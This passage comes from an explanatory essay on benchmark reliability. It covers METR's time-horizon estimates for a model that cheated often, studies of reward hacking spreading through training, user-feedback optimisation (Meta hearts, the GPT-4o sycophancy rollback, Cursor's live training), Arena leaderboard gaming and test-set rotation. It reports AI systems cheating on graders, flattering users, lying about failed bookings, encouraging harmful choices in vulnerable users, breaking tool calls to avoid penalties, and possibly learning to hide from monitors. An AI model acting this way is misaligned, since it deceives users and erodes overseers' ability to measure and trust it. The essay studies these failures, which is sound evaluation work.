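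Still, broken checkers also occur outside experiments. Audits have found faulty tests in popular benchmarks. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and many of them had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher investigated and found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

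### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators who detect cheating must still decide what to do with those attempts. METR (2026) faced this decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher rate of detected cheating on METR's standard harness than any other public model METR had tested. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

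| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Either of the other two estimates would put it well ahead of Opus 4.6.

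All three ways of treating a cheating attempt affect the estimate. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which the Cybench results suggest is often wrong. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so its interval runs to 11,400 hours.

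METR does not regard any of these numbers as robust. It instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Whether the habit spreads

If a loop edits only a harness, its hacks are in code that somebody can find and delete. Training the model on its own high-scoring attempts is more worrying, because some of those attempts may be hacks, and the model might learn from them to cheat on other tasks too.

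The most direct evidence that this can happen comes from two training experiments cited by Phan and colleagues. In 2024, Denison and colleagues found that rewarding a model for simple kinds of gaming could lead it to tamper with its own reward. In 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained agents on deliberately vulnerable tasks, and in simulated tests the agents attacked other organisations' systems to get higher rewards. Both groups were trying to produce the behaviour, so we can't infer from the results how often it follows from ordinary training with a few accidental flaws.

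A third study, by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, addresses that question more directly. As Kouremetis and colleagues summarise it, reinforcement learning systematically makes models more sensitive to what the grader prefers, relative to what the user or developer intends. A model trained this way could cheat on many kinds of task without having practised any particular hack.

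Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. In a 2025 test by Palisade Research, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 hacked a chess environment in 88% of runs, while ordinary chat models did so only after a nudge. On matched CheatBench tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than three newer models, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues and partly because they used a smaller share of those they found. More reinforcement learning might explain why some models cheated more in both tests, but so might other differences between the models.

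There is also evidence against a general habit of cheating. METR's 2025 tests found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks and in over 30% on research engineering tasks. In CheatBench, GPT-6 Sol cheated in every writing task and in none of the software tasks. Some of this variation must come from differences in opportunity, so it doesn't rule out a common tendency. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model that learns to cheat in one place will cheat everywhere. The same is true of the finding that one sentence cut GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate from 47% to under 5%.

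Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between cheating and ability. They report that the UK AI Security Institute reached the same conclusion and attributed much of the cheating to the specifics of alignment training. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which come from the same company, have CheatBench rates of 11% and 46%. The most likely explanation is that training on hackable tasks can spread cheating to other tasks, but that how far it spreads depends heavily on the rest of the training.

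A low measured rate of cheating may mean only that some cheating went undetected. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote CheatBench, warns in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that training may inadvertently teach models to hide from their monitors. METR says GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and that if later models appeared much better behaved, it would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A score for honesty is also a proxy that agents can game. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run in 2026 after agents learned to collect a reward for honesty by filling their answers with disclaimers.

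## User feedback and usage data as objectives

The previous section described agents that fooled checkers built by developers. A company with millions of users can instead optimise for user responses, such as thumbs-up clicks or accepted suggestions. Users set their own tasks and care about the results, so there is no answer file for an agent to find. But the users who respond aren't a random sample, and they often respond before they know how well the help worked. The system also talks to the people who score it, so it can influence their responses without helping them more.

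### Who clicks

Suppose a company compares two versions of an assistant by the share of users who click an approval button. System A satisfies 70% of its users, and 2% of those click. System B satisfies 60%, and 3% of those click. Dissatisfied users never click. (The numbers are invented.)

A: 0.70 × 0.02 = 1.4%

B: 0.60 × 0.03 = 1.8%

B gets more clicks than A but satisfies fewer users. Perhaps B is chattier, which makes its satisfied users more inclined to thank it with a click. B gets more clicks whenever its satisfied users click at more than 7/6 the rate of A's, so a 17% difference in users' readiness to click can hide a ten-point difference in satisfaction.

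More data makes this worse. With a million users for each system, the 0.4-point gap is more than 20 standard errors, so the company would be almost certain of the wrong conclusion. A survey of about 350 randomly chosen users of each system would detect the true difference in satisfaction four times out of five, provided nearly all of them answered honestly.

### Hearts at Meta

Meta encountered this kind of bias when it trained a chatbot on "Love" reactions, the heart emojis users can attach to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of replies get one. The hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart.

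Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get hearts. The model sometimes marked down justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed and varying the weight on predicted hearts. In a live experiment, each version answered at least a million prompts.

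| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, trained on expert annotators' judgements. The score fell even though training also optimised for it.

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. But the goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If replies with "bye" get twice as many hearts as other replies, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% should increase hearts by only about 2%. Much of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which is harder to call reward hacking because some users may want it. The gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, and nobody knows what the users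 who gave no heart thought of the change.

Before this experiment, Han and colleagues had checked the reward model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts. Its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts measured in live experiments. The team suggests using the model, together with other checks, to block releases that users would like less. But the correlation shows only that this offline test predicts hearts. An offline test that predicted clicks perfectly would also choose system B.

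Their evidence that hearts reflect something more lasting is a link with retention. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. The analysis controlled for first-day use, but people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back, so the link doesn't show that a chatbot trained to collect hearts will keep more of its users. Retention itself would be a slower target, and Han and colleagues found very long-term signals much harder to model.

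### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it put pleasing users ahead of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

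Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift. The account includes no figures and no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed.

Before release, OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, including those of behaviour, and users in a small live experiment seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they hadn't been told to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

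The offline tests and the live experiment gave the same wrong result, and neither was much of a check on the other. OpenAI's live experiments judge a model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just started to use as a reward signal. A model trained to get more thumbs-up should get more of them in a live experiment whether or not it gives better help. The offline tests could have caught the problem only if somebody had thought to test for flattery. A production metric not used in training would have been a better check.

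OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals for two days after the full release, and by that Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. User feedback was one of those signals, but the company doesn't say which was decisive.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to stop a launch, even when live experiments look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This may be the hardest promise to keep, because long-term satisfaction is slow to measure.

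A more accurate reward model might not have helped. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses training with reward models, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its analysis, sycophancy persists even with an ideal reward model and unlimited data, because the bias is in people's preferences. It proposes correcting the reward.

It is less settled how much preference training causes sycophancy in actual models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that findings are mixed partly because of how researchers measure sycophancy. They often measure how frequently a model changes its answer after a user makes a claim. A model may change its answer because the claim had a large effect or because its initial confidence was low, and the later stages of training mostly affect that confidence.

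### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Flattery is a fairly mild way to influence a rating. About half a year before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied more harmful ones in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over several rounds on ratings from users simulated by another language model.

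In one setting, the assistant had to book something, such as a flight, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. A real traveller might not discover that the booking had failed until they reached the airport, after they had rated the conversation.

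Williams and colleagues trained a model on ratings from simulated users in a setting modelled on therapy. The users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in, so the model learned to encourage them. In a second version, only 2% of users rewarded this and the rest rated sensibly. The model still learned to encourage the 2%, whom it could recognise from details about their character, and gave everybody else appropriate advice. Behaviour this rare has little effect on averages, and someone who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with such a user. The model also scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

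The countermeasures had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added conversations meant to teach safe behaviour, which at one point made up 75% of the training data. This did little to stop the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which the filter detected less reliably.

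The users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward bad behaviour. The researchers also concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that optimisation will find such users if they exist, but it doesn't show how many there are. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were right.

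Live training at Meta had much milder effects: the model mostly became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. However, Han and colleagues did not look for harm to a small group of users. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so a company should probably look for such harm there first.

### Live training at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained two of its models on what programmers do with the models' output. Response bias is a smaller problem here than with hearts, because ignoring a suggestion is also a response.

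Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

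so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The penalty matters. If the reward were the number of acceptances, the model would gain by showing as many suggestions as possible. If it were the acceptance rate, the model could show only trivial suggestions that nobody would reject.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore seem to have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with fewer interruptions. That looks like a real improvement, although these figures don't measure the quality of the accepted code.

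The second model, Composer, is an agent that edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a loop that turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, checks the new version for regressions on offline tests and releases it. The loop can run as often as every five hours. In live experiments, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. An edit that survives is better evidence than a click, but the post doesn't specify how long it had to survive or give margins of error.

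Jackson and colleagues disclose two cases of reward hacking. In one, the loop originally discarded every example with an invalid call to the tools Composer uses to read files and run commands. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then got no penalty.

An invented example shows how much reward an agent can gain this way. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. An agent that tries everything succeeds on 55% of tasks and earns 0.1 on average. If it breaks its tool call on every hard task, only the easy ones count, so its average reward rises to 0.8 while its success rate across all tasks falls to 45%. This is response bias again, but here the system controls which cases go missing. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples.

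In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so that part couldn't penalise it for code it didn't write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, but the reward didn't discourage asking too often, and the rate of editing would have collapsed without a correction. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

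Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but is also less likely to go unnoticed, because real users want their work done and will object. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. That is true, but it is uncertain whether the reward does capture what users want. The fault with the clarifying questions showed up in a metric that somebody was watching, but other bugs could take a month to surface. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and at one release every five hours, about 144 newer versions would have gone out before anyone found such a bug.

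### Votes on the Arena

Public preference votes are also a harvested metric. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by D points should win a share of their contests equal to

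1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited data from about two million contests and found that a few companies tested many unreleased models in private and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 such models shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

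Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about how much this inflates scores. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported gains of about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 points from testing 20, which are hard to reconcile. Arena replied that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also said that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, under a policy that has been public since March 2024.

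A rough calculation supports the operators about luck. With 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. They present the gap as an advantage from multiple submissions, but it is well within the margin of error, so it shows only that a lucky submission can gain a few places.

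They also submitted two different versions of another model, which scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that chance would rarely produce. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, argues that real differences like this are not a problem, since a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model. That is fair if the version voters prefer is also better for the people who will use it. But if voters simply like longer answers, the advantage will persist as new votes come in.

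Llama 4 is the best-known example. Meta's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, gave a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version ranked second. The leaderboard's operators then published more than 2,000 of its contests, which showed that it wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. It fell to fifth after a statistical adjustment for style. The standard version that Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd.

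The fall from second to 32nd probably exaggerates the difference in quality. The Decoder points out that leaderboard scores are often very close, and that some older models ranked above widely used newer ones.

The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the submission had "Experimental" in its name. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun later told the *Financial Times*, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

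Developers can also train on the prompts that Arena's visitors write. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an offline benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so the gain was mostly specific to Arena-style prompts. Arena objects that the result doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge.

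The policy LMArena (2025) published in September still lets all developers test several variants in private, and the operators share conversations from those tests with them. A model tested before its release now has a preliminary score until it collects enough fresh votes. This should remove most of the luck from its final score, but not an advantage that comes from voters' tastes. A style adjustment can correct only for features somebody has thought to measure, such as length and formatting, so a model that wins votes by agreeing with people would keep its lead.

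## Versioned and rotated test sets

Arena collects fresh votes on a model after its release, which keeps a lucky early score from lasting. Benchmark makers can give a system fresh tasks for the same reason. Rotation replaces test tasks on a schedule or when a set condition is met, so a leaked or overused task distorts scores only temporarily. But scores from before and after a rotation come from different sets of tasks. Comparing them requires versioning, which means recording exactly which tasks, tests, harness, judge and budget produced each score.

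### Dated, private and generated tasks

A model can't have memorised a task written after its training data ended. LiveCodeBench uses programming contest problems with known publication dates, so testers can limit a model's score to problems published after its training cutoff.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the approach for real software problems. Its pipeline began with about 450,000 pull requests, which are code changes proposed to a project, and kept those that resolved a reported issue and came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each project. The pipeline accepted a task only if some tests failed before the human fix, all of those passed after it, and the tests that had passed before still passed. This produced 21,336 tasks, 294 of which make up the benchmark.

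Automation lets new tasks keep arriving, but it makes their quality harder to control. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict how human reviewers would judge each task. Its predictions matched the reviewers' judgments 67% of the time on whether the tests were fair and 79% of the time on whether the issue was clear. However, 329 of the 413 issues used to check the clarity predictions had the same label, so always predicting that label would have been right 80% of the time.

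*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) combined dated tasks with a replacement schedule. It had about 1,000 questions in six subjects, many drawn from recent contests, news articles, research abstracts and datasets. The plan was to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest tasks and those on which current models scored highest, and to keep new questions unpublished for a month. The first update added 90 questions and the second replaced 132, a little less than a sixth.

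Keeping tasks private protects them for longer, because developers can't train on tasks they don't have. The research organisation Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. However, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. If OpenAI's models did much better on that subset than on the rest, and other companies' models did not, the access would be the likely reason.

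Keeping a test set private doesn't prevent the adaptive overfitting described earlier, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. It also means fewer people can find mistakes in the tasks.

Generating variants produces fresh questions with little effort. White and colleagues reworded contest problems and changed the order of the answers, built harder mathematics questions from random components, and inserted spelling mistakes into new research abstracts for models to correct. Memorised answers don't work on such variants, but a shortcut that fits the template still does. In an extreme case, a program won unseen ALFWorld games without calling its model.

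Some benchmark makers replace tasks only when something has gone wrong with them. In version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks: two that every current model could solve, two that models refused to do, two with public solutions, and two with unresolved faults. A task counts as too easy only if every model in every family of the latest generation solves it five times out of five. Such a task can't distinguish between current models, but removing it still changes their scores. If a system solves 70 of 100 tasks and ten of those 70 are removed as too easy, its score falls from 70% to 67% (60 of 90), although it is as capable as before.

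### What a version must record

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much a score can change while the model and tasks stay the same. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported on the same day that Astra scored 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

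Each figure is the best of six settings for reasoning effort. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter and 98.6% with it. With the adapter, it still scored 96.7% when reasoning effort was set to none, well above its best score without the adapter. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000.

The two harnesses measure different things, so neither figure is the true score. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a large improvement, but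 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much the older model gained from preserved reasoning and condensed conversations.

The effect of a harness can also depend on the budget per task. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re moved an OpenAI model from the Codex harness to Terminus-2, and its accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget closed the gap, so the agent had mostly been running out of time. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that Terminus-2 made the model less capable.

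A useful record therefore covers at least five things:

| Part | What to save | Change that could otherwise go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Wording, files and exact software versions | An outside package changes and breaks a task |
| Tests | Checking code or answer key | A rewritten test accepts more solutions |
| Harness | Prompts, tools, memory and control code | One system keeps its earlier reasoning and another loses it |
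| Judge model | Exact model, prompt and settings | A new judge prefers longer answers |
| Budget | Time, tokens, attempts and hardware | One system gets more tries |

Terminal-Bench's version numbers show how a change affects existing scores. If the first number changes, testers must rerun every system, because the tasks, prompts, tools or resources are different. If the second changes, they can regrade saved attempts, because only the tests or the judge changed. If the third changes, as it does after a correction to the documentation, old scores remain valid. Version 4.0 has a new first number because it removed tasks and changed the resources.

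Regrading can correct a finished system's score, but it can't undo the selections the loop made while producing that system. If a faulty test rejected a good harness in round two, the loop would have built its later candidates on a different parent, and regrading can't recover the candidates it would have built on the rejected harness.

### Repairs and retirements

Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 in May after repairing 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine tasks relied on outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight didn't allow enough time or computing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. For example, one task specified a PostgreSQL query, but its tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect. User reports prompted many of the fixes.

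The repairs raised the score of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, by about 12 points. A developer who measured an old harness on version 2.0 and an evolved one on 2.1 could therefore credit the search with a large gain that came from the repairs. The ranking of the agents changed much less. Buchanan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.958 across 19 agents (1 would mean an identical order), which corresponds to a typical move of one or two places. The faulty version therefore still ranked the agents reasonably well, although its scores were not a good guide to how capable each one was.

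FrontierMath needed more repairs. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The second version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of 50 problems needed correction or removal. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a secondary account, says that scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly the same, much as with Terminal-Bench.

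SWE-bench Verified was already a corrected version of SWE-bench. To make it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the task didn't ask for.

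The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If those 82 were impossible to solve honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI also found contamination when it had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) over up to 15 turns per problem. Each model reproduced details of some problems or their official fixes. The two faults reinforce each other, because a model that remembers the official fix can supply the unmentioned function name, while one that only solves the problem fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning used the software's release notes to identify a parameter the task had not specified. At high scores, further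 gains may therefore depend more on memory than on programming skill.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later that year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken, or 34% of the public tasks. Both reviews could have missed faults in the 445 tasks that the filter passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

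The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but the engineers' count leaves only 482 sound ones, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Lenient tests could explain some of those passes, but the engineers chose leniency as the main fault for only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. In the other cases, the model must have guessed the unstated requirements, remembered them or found the solution somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

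### Linking an old score to a new one

The surest way to compare systems across versions of a test set is to run every system on the new version. White and colleagues planned to do this for LiveBench by limiting the leaderboard to 50 models and testing them on about 200 new questions each month. Retesting is harder when a single run costs $19,000, as with Astra, or when a company has withdrawn the old model. Testers then have to estimate the missing score.

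Suppose that system B scores 70% on an old test set and 40% on a new one, and that system C scores 50% on the new set but nobody ran it on the old one. C does better than B on the new set, but its score is 20 points lower than B's score on the old set.

Adding B's 30-point drop to C's score would give 80%. The same rule would give a system with 75% on the new set an impossible 105% on the old one. The log-odds scale avoids this problem. For a score p, the log-odds are

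L(p) = ln( p/(1 − p) )

B's log-odds are 0.85 on the old set and −0.41 on the new one, so the old set is easier by 1.25. C's log-odds on the new set are 0, which puts it at 1.25 on the old set. Converting back gives

1/(1 + exp(−1.25)) ≈ 78%

B's odds of solving a task were 3.5 times as high on the old set, so C's odds rise from 1 to 3.5.

This estimate assumes that moving from the new set to the old one shifts every system's log-odds by the same amount. Contamination breaks that assumption. If B had seen some of the old tasks in training and would have scored 60% on the old set without that exposure, the correct shift would be 0.81 and C's estimate would fall to 69%. Developers often replace a test because they suspect it has leaked, and if it has, linking the two sets through a contaminated system inflates the other systems' estimates too.

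The estimate is also noisy. With 100 tasks in each set and independent errors, sampling alone gives a 95% interval for C of about 63% to 88%. With 500 tasks in each, the interval narrows to about 72% to 83%. Running several systems on both sets makes the estimate of the shift more precise and tests the assumption that the shift is the same for every system. If system D scored 60% on the old set and 50% on the new one, linking through D would put C at 60% instead of 78%, and the testers would know that the assumption was wrong.

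### Item response theory and overlap periods

Even without contamination, the shift may vary because a test set contains tasks of different difficulty. Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, deals with this by modelling each task separately. In a common version, the probability that system i solves task j is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ_i is the system's ability and b_j is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The discrimination a_j is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

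Suppose a_j is 1 for every task. All the old tasks have difficulty 0, while half the new ones have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2. A system with ability 0 scores 50% on both sets, so linking the sets through this system gives a shift of zero. A system with ability 2 scores 74% on the new set, so the link would predict 74% on the old set, but the system would actually score 88%. A model that estimates each task's difficulty can predict this correctly, but the two overall scores don't contain enough information to do so.

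The scale has no natural zero, since adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Two test sets can therefore share a scale only if some tasks appear in both or some systems attempt both. The method also needs data from more than a handful of systems, because for 100 tasks it has to estimate 200 task parameters and an ability for each system. It also assumes that one number can describe a system's ability. A leaked task violates this assumption because it is easy only for the systems that saw it. Testers can use such mismatches to look for leaks.

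To collect data for linking, testers keep the old set in use for a while after introducing the new one and run the same systems on both. LiveBench gets some overlap automatically, since about five sixths of the questions survive each update. After six months, however, few or none of the original questions remain, so a comparison with the first version depends on a chain of links. If each link has an independent error of the same size, the error after six links is about 2.4 times the error of one link.

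Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, proposed a protocol for rotating benchmarks. The index is meant to measure how well companies use AI, and it relies partly on a composite of public benchmark scores. Barr would remove a benchmark in the next annual cycle once the five best models solve more than 90% of it on average. The replacement must differ from the benchmarks already in the composite, an independent laboratory must have validated it, and its scores must correlate with performance on relevant real tasks. For 90 days, Barr would calculate one version of the composite with the old benchmark and another with the new one, and join the two series as statisticians do for a consumer price index when the basket of goods changes.

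The protocol is untested, and the benchmarks it names reveal some weaknesses. In February 2026, Barr described SWE-bench Verified, with scores at 80%, as approaching the 90% trigger for replacement. If about 16% of its problems were impossible, a model could have reached that trigger only by already knowing some of the answers. Four months later, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks Barr planned to use as a successor. An annual cycle also looks slow compared with the eight-month rise in SWE-bench Pro scores.

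A 90% trigger also makes the estimated shift between the old and new tests less precise, because the overlap begins when the old test is nearly saturated. With 100 tasks, a score of 90% has a standard error of 0.33 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.20 for a score of 50%. Starting the overlap when the best models reach about 60% or 70% would help, but running both tests for longer would cost more.

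### How much rotation helps

The main evidence for using fresh tasks comes from models' performance on old ones. White and colleagues cite two studies in which models did much worse on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, that were published after their training cutoffs. In one of the studies, performance on the older problems also correlated with how often each problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. This correlation is more direct evidence of memorisation than the drop, which might have occurred because later problems were harder. However, the problems that people copy most could also be the easiest. Badertdinov and colleagues compared models on SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Verified, and concluded more cautiously that contamination might have inflated some of the SWE-bench Verified scores.

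These comparisons support using fresh tasks to measure a system. They don't show that rotation makes a self-improvement loop produce better systems, because none of them included the same loop run with and without rotation. The ImageNet replication also showed that lower scores on new tasks don't prove the earlier scores were inflated.

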